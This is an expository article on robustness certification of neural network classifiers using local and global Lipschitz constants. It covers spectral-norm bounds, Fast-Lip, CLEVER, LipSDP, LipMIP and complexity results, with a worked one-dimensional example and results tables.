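# Local and global Lipschitz constants in robustness certification

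## How a Lipschitz constant certifies a prediction

A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Researchers can use this bound to prove that no sufficiently small change to a given input will alter the class a neural network predicts for it. They call such a proof a certificate.

A smaller Lipschitz constant gives a stronger certificate. A global constant covers all inputs, so a single computation serves every prediction. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so it must be computed again for each input, but it is never larger than the global constant and is often far smaller. Early researchers held that useful certificates require local constants, because the global constants of ordinary networks are very large. Later researchers, notably from 2021 onward, argued that one global constant is enough if engineers design and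 train the network to keep it small.

### Adversarial perturbations

Interest in certificates grew out of a weakness in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make accurate networks misclassify an image by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. They used numerical optimization to search for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign the image to a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded on every sample they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise so strong that people could hardly read the images still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimized patterns with about 6% of that noise's standard deviation left none.

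Engineers have proposed many defences against these adversarial perturbations, and attackers have broken many of them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports that soon after a leading machine-learning conference announced its selection that year, researchers found that many of the accepted defences did not adequately protect their networks. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed, whereas a certificate guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the prediction.

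### What a certificate establishes

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally robust at an input x with radius ε if it makes the same prediction on every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Unless stated otherwise, ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around x. A classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary where the prediction switches. The aim is robustness at the inputs that matter, such as real photographs.

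A certifier is a procedure that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves local robustness or returns no certificate. It is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it certifies every robust one. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so in practice the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

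Certification by Lipschitz constant gives up completeness and keeps soundness. When it returns no certificate, the input may really be fragile, or the bound may simply be too loose. Li and colleagues rank Lipschitz bounds as the loosest of the deterministic methods they compare, with the proviso that the bounds can be tight for networks specially regularized to have small ones. (Probabilistic certifiers also exist and accept a small chance of a false certificate. A Lipschitz certificate, in exact arithmetic, carries no such chance.)

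A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may resist every known attack even though there is no way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier can always be certified exactly, because the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

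The usual measure of success is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at radius ε. It is also called verified-robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. Accuracy under a concrete attack is an upper bound on that share, since an attack can miss adversarial perturbations.

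### From a slope to a radius

A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

If one value of K satisfies this condition for a function, every larger value does too. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) calls the smallest such value the "minimal Lipschitz constant". This is the global Lipschitz constant proper, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a differentiable function with a single output, it equals the gradient's greatest length over all inputs (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

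A Lipschitz bound is a computed number guaranteed to be at least the true Lipschitz constant. Certificates for deep networks rely on such bounds because the true constant is usually infeasible to compute. An overestimate only shrinks the certified radius, but an underestimate can yield false certificates, which is why *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) requires upper bounds on a network's sensitivity.

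A certificate is simplest to derive with two classes. Let f have a single output whose sign gives the prediction. To change the prediction, a perturbation δ must move the output from f(x) to zero, a change of |f(x)|. But δ can change the output by at most K‖δ‖, so every perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K leaves the sign unchanged. This bound is the certified radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* with a double cone for a one-dimensional input. Two lines with slopes K and −K pass through the point (x, f(x)), and the graph of f must stay between them. The certified radius is the distance from x to the point where either line reaches zero.

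With several classes the network outputs a vector of logits, and K now bounds the Euclidean length of the change in that whole vector. Suppose that a perturbation lowers the top logit by a and raises some rival by b. The lead over that rival shrinks by a + b. Since a and b are two entries of the vector of changes, a² + b² cannot exceed K²‖δ‖². For a given sum of squares, a + b is largest when the two are equal, so the worst case is a = b = K‖δ‖/√2, and the lead shrinks by √2 · K‖δ‖. The prediction holds as long as the margin is larger than that, which gives

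certified radius = margin / (√2 · K).

The √2 appears because an attacker does best by splitting the damage equally between lowering the top logit and raising the runner-up. The two-class formula has no √2 because its f already acts as the difference between two logits. The factor also depends on the distance used. If we measure both perturbations and logit changes by the largest change in any single entry, the top logit can fall by the full K‖δ‖ while a rival rises by the same amount, so the divisor becomes 2K. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that these factors can't be improved knowing only K, because for each distance there is a function with that constant for which a perturbation of exactly the certified length produces a tie.

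Knowing more than K helps. Leino and colleagues first bound each logit separately, by K_i for class i, so the predicted class j's lead over class i shrinks by at most (K_i + K_j)ε. They then replace the sum with a constant for the difference of the two logits, which is never worse. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute such a constant by bounding the network up to its last layer and multiplying by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the two vectors are nearly the same, most perturbations change both logits by similar amounts, so the lead hardly changes.

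The margin alone does not determine the certified radius, which also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the radius does not change.

### The local version

The argument for two classes used the constant only along the way from x to the perturbed input. It is enough, then, to know how fast f changes near x. The local Lipschitz constant K(x, R) is the largest ratio of output change to input change over pairs of points inside the ball of radius R around x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the corresponding certificate. For two classes it reads

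certified radius = the smaller of |f(x)| / K(x, R) and R.

Hein and Andriushchenko's proof integrates the gradient along the straight line from x to x + δ. If x + δ is inside the ball of radius R around x, the whole line is too, so the largest gradient in the ball limits the total change in f. The certified radius is capped at R because a constant computed inside the ball doesn't limit how f changes outside it. One can choose any R and keep the value that certifies the largest radius. A larger R raises the cap but can bring in steeper parts of the function. To test a fixed radius ε, one bounds the constant over the ball of radius ε and checks that |f(x)| > ε · K(x, ε). Hein and Andriushchenko also show that the certificate is exact for linear classifiers, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Their theorem assumes a differentiable network. Weng and colleagues used one-sided derivatives to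 extend the argument to ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere.

The local constant cannot exceed the global one, because a ball contains only some of the pairs of inputs that count towards the global constant. The local constant is harder to bound for a deep network, and researchers have devised special methods for doing so.

### Spectral norms and the layer-wise bound

A standard network is a chain of simple functions, so multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches differences by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 6.

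Most layers are linear, meaning that they multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. In Euclidean distance, the exact constant is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The same rule applies to convolutions, which are also linear, and to batch normalization, which after training amounts to a fixed rescaling. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. If a skip connection adds a block's input to its output, the constants add, giving a bound of 1 + K for a block with constant K. Programs usually find spectral norms by the power method, which repeatedly applies W and its transpose to a vector until the vector turns towards the direction that W stretches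 most.

The product of all these factors is the layer-wise bound. Szegedy and colleagues published the factors for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, ignoring the network's normalization layers. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial perturbations, but large bounds do not prove that they exist.

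The layer-wise bound takes little compute and needs to be calculated only once after training. However, it can overestimate the true constant because it multiplies worst cases that may never coincide. The true constant equals the product only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU zeroes any part of the result.

### A worked example

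A network with one input, three ReLU units and two classes is enough to show how far apart these constants can lie:

f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 5 · ReLU(x − 3).

The example input is x = 0, where f(0) = 2. Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the graph rises with slope 1 until x = 3, where f reaches 5, and then falls with slope −4. It crosses zero at x = −2 and x = 4.25. The nearer crossing is 2 away from the input, so a perfect certifier would return a radius of 2.

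The first layer multiplies x by the weights (1, −1, 1), which have length √3, and the output layer has the weights (1, −1, −5), which have length √27. The layer-wise bound is therefore √3 · √27 = 9, which certifies a radius of 2/9, or about 0.22. The true global constant is the steepest slope, 4, which certifies a radius of 0.5. The function never reaches a slope of 9, partly because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never active together and partly because (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −5) do not point in the same direction. The slope is 1 between −2 and 2, so the local constant on the ball of radius 2 is 1, and the local certificate gives the full distance of 2. If the ball extended past x = 3, it would include the steep piece, which would raise the constant to 4 and reduce the certified radius to 0.5.

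The constant must hold over the whole ball, because the slope at the input alone can give a radius that is far too large. At x = 2.9, the output is 4.9 and the slope is 1, which would give a radius of 4.9, although the boundary is only 1.35 away. The constant of 4, which holds across the steep piece, gives a sound radius of about 1.2. These constants and the radii computed from them depend on more than the predictions, since another function with the same sign as f at every input can have a smaller global constant.

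The order of the radii, 0.22, 0.5 and 2, holds in general. Tsuzuku and colleagues write it as a chain of inequalities, in which the radius from the computed bound is at most the radius from the true global constant, which is at most the radius from the local constant, which is at most the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. They estimated the three gaps on a small convolutional network with no special regularization. The computed bound was 39.9 times the global constant, the global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest perturbation that an attack could find was 1.82 times the radius from the local constant. Nearly all of the loss came from the crude computation of the constant rather than from the use of a global one. The 39.9 is if anything too high, because they used the steepest slope found by a search in place of the true global constant. In the one-dimensional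 example, the step from local to global loses more than the crude bound does, a factor of 4 compared with 2.25.

### The radii used in tests

Experiments with Euclidean distance mostly use two benchmark datasets with conventional radii. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the radius is 1.58, or 0.3 in easier tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, it is 36/255, or about 0.14. These radii assume pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

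*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) explains the radii 1.58 and 36/255. Researchers had been limiting the change to any single value to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and the paper uses Euclidean balls with about the same volume as the regions those limits allow. It multiplies each limit by √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, d = 784 turns 0.1 into 1.58. The CIFAR-10 radius fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting each pixel's three colour values separately, as a network does, would have given about 63/255.

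The two radii allow very different changes to the pixels. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. On MNIST, a radius of 1.58 is enough to turn two pixels from black to white, or to shift every pixel by about 14 steps. This radius is close to the largest that makes sense for MNIST, since the closest two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart and balls of radius 1.58 around them nearly touch.

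A layer-wise bound is far too loose to certify an ordinary network even at the small CIFAR-10 radius. Leino and colleagues trained such a network conventionally, and it classified 85.7% of test images correctly. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient step by step within the ball, 31.9% were still classified correctly, but the certified accuracy was 0.0%.

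## Local constants: why they seemed necessary and how they are bounded

Early work on certification argued that a certifier should bound the slope near each input and ignore the rest of the input space. The certified radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, so a useful radius needs a small constant. Trained networks have enormous global bounds, but their outputs change slowly around real images.

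Several groups found evidence that global bounds are enormous, an early example being AlexNet's layer-wise bound of about 790,000. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, recomputed the factor for each layer and obtained bounds of 2,510 for a trained AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier. The largest ratios of output change to input change that they found by sampling were 0.0073 and 0.048, respectively. The true constant must lie between the sampled ratio and the bound, so for GoogleNet it could be anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴. Depth makes the problem worse because the layer-wise bound may lose a multiplicative factor at every activation layer, as Virmaux and Scaman (2018) showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

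Bounds of this size certify almost nothing. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the layer-wise bound to a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and obtained an average certified radius of 0.0003, although the attack they ran on the same network needed an average perturbation of 0.97.

### Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem and experiments

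Hein and Andriushchenko support the argument with their theorem and a direct comparison. With several classes, they apply the local certificate to the difference f_c − f_j between the logits of the predicted class c and each rival class j. The smallest of the resulting radii holds against all rivals. They call K_j, the local Lipschitz constant of this difference, the local cross-Lipschitz constant.

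Computing K_j requires a bound on the gradient over a whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for networks with a single hidden layer of softplus units, which are smooth approximations of ReLUs. The derivative of a softplus unit depends only on the unit's input and increases with it. Inside the ball, the input of a unit with weight vector u moves by at most R‖u‖, so the derivative lies between its values at the two ends of that range. The squared length of the gradient is a sum over pairs of units, each term a fixed coefficient times the two units' derivatives. Using the largest derivatives where the coefficient is positive and the smallest where it is negative gives an upper bound. The technique extends to deeper networks in principle, but this requires handling almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation rises quickly.

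Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and compared the radii that their local bound and a global bound gave for each test image. The global bound multiplies the spectral norm of the first layer by the length of the difference between two output weight vectors. It gave the smaller radius in every setting. Without regularization, the global radius averaged 69% of the local one on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. The lowest figure was 13%, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hein and Andriushchenko considered it obvious that global guarantees for deeper networks would be too coarse to use.

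The comparison is between a carefully computed local bound and a crude global one, so it does not isolate the effect of locality. Part of the gain comes from the more careful calculation, and Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates suggest that this part can be large.

Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty equal to the average squared length of ∇f_l − ∇f_m over the training images and all pairs of classes l and m, which flattens the differences between logits at the training data. On MNIST this raised the certified radii and forced an attack to use longer perturbations, with similar or better test error. For one handwritten 1, the attack changed the prediction with a perturbation of length 1.2 after ordinary weight decay and 2.6 after the new penalty. On CIFAR-10 the certified radii did not improve significantly. For 32-layer residual networks, the attack needed perturbations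 two to three times longer than with weight decay or dropout, and accuracy was slightly lower, but Hein and Andriushchenko had no way to certify networks of that depth. They called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

The penalty also widened the gap between the two bounds on MNIST, where the global radius fell to 21% of the local one. This is probably because the penalty acts only at the training images, so the function can still be steep elsewhere.

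### The premise that the network is fixed

Hein and Andriushchenko also argued that global constants are poorly suited even to an ideal robust classifier, which would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, but a local constant can be smaller where the classifier is nearly flat.

The description fits many trained networks, but a network can be robust without fitting it. Suppose one class is at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. A function that rises from −1 to 1 with slope 100 around zero and is flat elsewhere separates them. Its global constant of 100 certifies a radius of only 0.01 at each point, whereas a local constant certifies 0.99. The function f(x) = x makes the same predictions everywhere, and its global constant of 1 certifies the full distance of 1. Yang and colleagues later proved a similar general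 result for classes separated by some distance.

The argument for local constants thus implicitly assumes that the network cannot be changed. That holds for an auditor who receives a finished network, but not for an engineer who is about to train one. Early experiments showed how much training matters. Weng and colleagues certified MNIST networks before and after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. They measured perturbations by the largest change to any pixel. With the same local algorithm, the average certified radius against a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 0.012 to 0.116 for a three-layer network and from 0.0015 to 0.050 for a four-layer one.

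### Finding the ReLUs that can switch

Most local methods use the fact that many ReLUs in a network cannot switch between active and inactive within a small ball. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. The gradient at a point is a product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair that has a one for every active ReLU and a zero for every inactive one. The gradient therefore changes only where some ReLU switches.

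Weng and colleagues built the algorithm Fast-Lip on this fact. It begins by computing a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of every ReLU over the ball. A ReLU is always active if l is at least zero, always inactive if u is at most zero, and uncertain otherwise. To carry the limits to the next layer, the algorithm encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). This gives the network up to that layer linear upper and lower bounds, which are easy to maximize and minimize over a ball.

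Fast-Lip then bounds each entry of the gradient. For a network with one hidden layer, the always-active ReLUs contribute a fixed amount to the entry. Each uncertain ReLU contributes either zero or a known number, so adding all the negative numbers to the fixed amount gives the lowest possible value, and adding all the positive ones gives the highest. For deeper networks, the algorithm repeats this layer by layer, with ranges in place of fixed numbers. It then collects the largest possible absolute value of each entry into a vector, whose length is an upper bound on the local constant.

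On the one-dimensional example from the previous section, f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 5 · ReLU(x − 3), Fast-Lip improves on the global constant but is still loose. In the ball of radius 2 around zero, the third ReLU is always inactive, so it adds nothing to the slope. The other two are uncertain, and each contributes 0 or 1. Fast-Lip therefore bounds the slope by 2 and certifies a radius of 1, which is twice the radius of 0.5 from the true global constant but half the correct radius of 2. The true slope is 1 throughout the ball, because exactly one of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is active at any point other than zero. Fast-Lip overestimates the slope because it treats the uncertain ReLUs as if they could switch independently.

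Weng and colleagues compared the resulting Euclidean radii with those of other methods. The table gives averages over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target. Fast-Lin uses the same parallel lines to bound the difference between two logits without computing a slope. CLEVER is an estimate from sampled gradients and has no guarantee. The attack gives an upper limit on the true radius.

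| Network | Layer-wise bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.284 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 1.244 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.423 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0765 | 0.640 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0413 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
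| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.515 | 0.973 |

Fast-Lip beats the layer-wise bound on four of the six networks, but does about three times worse on the four-layer MNIST network and the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. A true local constant cannot exceed the global one, so the worse results must come from how Fast-Lip estimates it. Fast-Lip finds the worst case for each gradient entry separately, and the worst cases of different entries may need ReLU states that cannot occur together. The ranges it computes also widen with every layer. Since both bounds are sound, a user can compute both and keep the larger certified radius.

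Fast-Lin gives a larger Euclidean radius than Fast-Lip on every network in the table. (When distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, Fast-Lip does better on the two-layer network, with 5.10 against 3.88.) So a local certificate does not need a Lipschitz constant. The outcome depends on how far the logits can move inside the ball, and bounding the steepest slope there is only one way to limit that movement.

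On a single processor core, Fast-Lip took between 0.2 seconds per image on the two-layer MNIST network and 96 seconds on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has more than 10,000 neurons. For two very small MNIST networks, Weng and colleagues could also use a solver called Reluplex to compute the exact radius, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The radius Fast-Lip certified was 35% of the exact one for the network with two layers of 20 neurons and 21% for the network with three.

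*RecurJac* (Zhang et al., 2018) refines the recursion. It computes upper and lower bounds on every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. It starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, using the signs of the known weights to decide which limit of each activation's derivative gives the worst case. The method accepts any activation whose derivative is never negative, not only ReLUs. It reduces to Fast-Lip with two layers of ReLUs, but the algorithms differ with more layers.

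Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, showed that *RecurJac* is in turn a special case of a broader scheme, and that it uses relatively loose intervals in the harder cases. Their scheme bounds the Clarke Jacobian, which extends the ordinary Jacobian to points where a ReLU switches and no single derivative exists. At such a point, it contains every weighted average of the Jacobians found arbitrarily close by. Suppose an entry z of a partly computed Jacobian lies between −1 and 1, and the next uncertain ReLU multiplies it by some δ between 0 and 1. An interval method gives only the range −1 to 1 for zδ. Linear bounds also give the range (z − 1)/2 to (z + 1)/2. Because this range depends on z, errors that an interval method would add up can partly cancel in later layers. Shi and colleagues apply the scheme to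 perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel. Splitting the problem into cases and bounding each separately can tighten the result further.

Very large networks require formulas that take less computation. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, bounded each linear layer jointly with the ReLUs after it and tracked which outputs of each layer must be zero. They could apply these bounds to AlexNet and VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, where the bounds were tighter than global ones and certified the largest radii then known for networks of that size. The advantage over global bounds shrinks as the ball grows. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020), which studies a single such layer, the local bound increases with the radius and approaches the spectral norm, because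 more ReLUs can switch.

### Estimating the constant from samples

Weng and colleagues extended the local certificate to ReLU networks and introduced CLEVER, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant statistically instead of bounding it. The algorithm draws random points from the ball of radius R around an input, computes the gradient of f_c − f_j at each, and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch of points. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. In extreme value theory, this is the recommended model for the largest values in samples of a quantity with a finite upper limit. CLEVER takes the upper limit of the fitted distribution as the local Lipschitz constant, divides the margin by it, and caps the result at R.

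The method computes one gradient per sampled point, which is possible for any network trained by gradient descent. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran it on a 121-layer network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes and is far too large for Fast-Lip.

The score is not a certificate, because the samples may miss the steepest part of the ball. With thousands of dimensions, a steep region can occupy so little of the volume that no sample of feasible size hits it, and the fitted curve then does not reflect it. The estimated constant is then too low and the radius too high. Some defences make this more likely by masking gradients, for instance by rounding pixel values, which makes the computed gradient zero or meaningless. The extended version replaces such steps with a differentiable approximation when it computes gradients.

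In practice the scores were plausible. On the two small networks that Reluplex could solve, CLEVER gave about 55% of the exact radius, and in every row of the table its score is below the perturbation size found by the attack. But a score can stay below the exact radius even when the constant is underestimated, because even the correct local constant usually certifies less than that radius. The bound assumes that the function falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

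### Semidefinite programs

Fast-Lip lets the ReLUs switch independently and then maximizes every gradient entry by itself. LipSDP, by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids the separate maximization and bounds the Euclidean length of the output change as a whole. It starts from what every ReLU does to a pair of inputs. If the input of ReLU i changes by aᵢ, its output changes by some bᵢ in the same direction and by no more than aᵢ. In a formula, bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the method looks for non-negative weights λᵢ and a number ρ such that

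‖f(u) − f(v)‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ · ‖u − v‖²

for every possible u − v and every possible choice of the bᵢ, including choices that no real ReLU would produce. The sum is never negative for the real network, so the inequality implies that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Because all terms are quadratic, the inequality holds everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. The construction for several layers is similar.

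For the one-dimensional example, solving the program by hand gives ρ = 25 and hence a bound of 5. The layer-wise bound is 9 and the true global constant is 4. The slope would be 5 if the third ReLU were active by itself, but the first is active whenever the third is.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer three versions. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight λ for each neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one for each layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for each pair of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate, but the added constraint is false. It requires that the outputs of two ReLUs never move apart by more than their inputs do. If one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from −2 to −1, the inputs stay 2 apart, but the gap between the outputs grows from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has slope 1 between 0 and 1, the program is feasible for every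 positive ρ, however small, and so returns a Lipschitz bound of essentially zero. The other two versions omit this constraint and remain sound.

On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and about 12 minutes for one with 3,000. The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues tried had 500 layers of 100 neurons. They split it into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes in total but reintroduced some of the looseness of the layer-wise bound. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues also report that the true constants were very close to a simple lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, this norm is not always a lower bound. For example, ReLU(x)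 − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

LipSDP bounds the global constant, using the fact that a ReLU's slope between any two points is from 0 to 1. The bound can be made local by fixing the slope at 0 for ReLUs that are always inactive inside the ball and at 1 for those that are always active there. In the one-dimensional example, this removes the third ReLU on the ball of radius 2 and lowers the bound from 5 to 2, the same value as Fast-Lip's.

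*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bounds the local constant with a semidefinite program that describes ReLUs more accurately, and gives a test on the dual problem that can confirm the bound is exact. Because the program becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, Ebihara and colleagues first construct a smaller network that behaves identically in a neighbourhood of the input, and analyse that instead.

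Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, addressed the amount of computation that deep networks require. Their earlier method, ECLipsE, split the large LipSDP problem into a chain of small ones, so that computation grows in proportion to depth. But it worked only with global constants and assumed that the lowest slope of every activation is zero, so it could not use the fact that an always-active ReLU has a lowest slope of 1. The new method accepts a separate slope range for every neuron. At each layer, it uses a Lipschitz bound for the preceding layers to limit how far each neuron's input can move within the ball, narrows the slope ranges accordingly, and passes the result to the next layer in a single matrix. A faster variant replaces the small optimization problems with explicit formulas.

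Xu and Sivaranjani report that their method runs several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary semidefinite programs and gives much tighter bounds than global methods. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre. No sound bound can be lower than that value, so the bound is nearly tight for very small balls. Their formulation covers feed-forward networks and Euclidean distance.

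### Exact computation and its hardness

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, found a way to compute the local constant exactly instead of bounding it. They first proved that the constant equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobian over the region. This result holds for networks with any number of outputs and any choice of distance.

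This result does not justify using the gradients that ordinary software computes. PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0. For the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x, it therefore returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, it would return 0 at x = 0, where the slope is 1. Jordan and Dimakis showed that such errors can occur only when too many ReLUs switch at the same place. If the weights are picked at random, the probability of this is zero.

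The LipMIP algorithm turns the search for the largest gradient into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise, and linear constraints tie this variable to the sign of the ReLU's input. The program also encodes each step of the gradient computation. Each step multiplies a number by one of the zero-one variables, which linear constraints can express exactly if the number has known bounds. A solver searches over combinations of the zero-one variables and discards groups of combinations when a bound shows they cannot contain the maximum. If the user stops the solver early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

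In its basic form, LipMIP handles networks with one output and measures distance by the largest change to any entry or by the sum of the absolute changes, since both can be expressed with linear constraints. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. They propose it mainly for measuring the error of faster methods. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses a related formulation with quadratic constraints to derive lower and upper bounds and conditions under which the two are equal.

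Exponential time is probably unavoidable. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the global Euclidean constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that approximation is also hard, for both local and global constants and for the two distances that LipMIP handles. Their theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. For small c, this factor grows almost in proportion to d, so the theorem rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

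Approximating the robust radius directly, without the constant, is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons, when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute changes. Their proof encodes the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element of a list, in a network. The network has one input per set, one hidden neuron per element, and an output that turns positive only if the chosen sets cover the whole list. In the simplest version, where inputs can only be 0 or 1, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

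These theorems concern the worst case over all ReLU networks. They explain why no fast method gives tight bounds for every network, but they do not rule out building a network whose constant is easy to bound.

### Certifying a network that someone else trained

The premise behind the argument for local constants holds for a finished network that cannot be retrained, and the choice of method then depends mostly on size. LipMIP gives exact answers for small networks. Fast-Lip and its successors suit networks with up to about ten thousand neurons, though Fast-Lin is often better for a user who needs only a radius. ECLipsE-Gen-Local suits deep feed-forward networks when the distance is Euclidean. LipSDP-Neuron has an advantage when there are many inputs to certify, because a single computation covers them all. Avant and Morgansen's formulas give proven bounds for networks as large as VGG-16.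 For much larger networks, CLEVER can rank them by apparent robustness but cannot certify a prediction.

All the certifying methods need the network's weights, and the radius they certify may be very small. On the three CIFAR-10 networks in Weng and colleagues' table, the best average certified radius was 0.077, about half the conventional test radius of 0.14, even though the target class was random, and a random class is usually harder for an attacker to reach than the nearest one.

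## The theorem that a global constant can certify the same points

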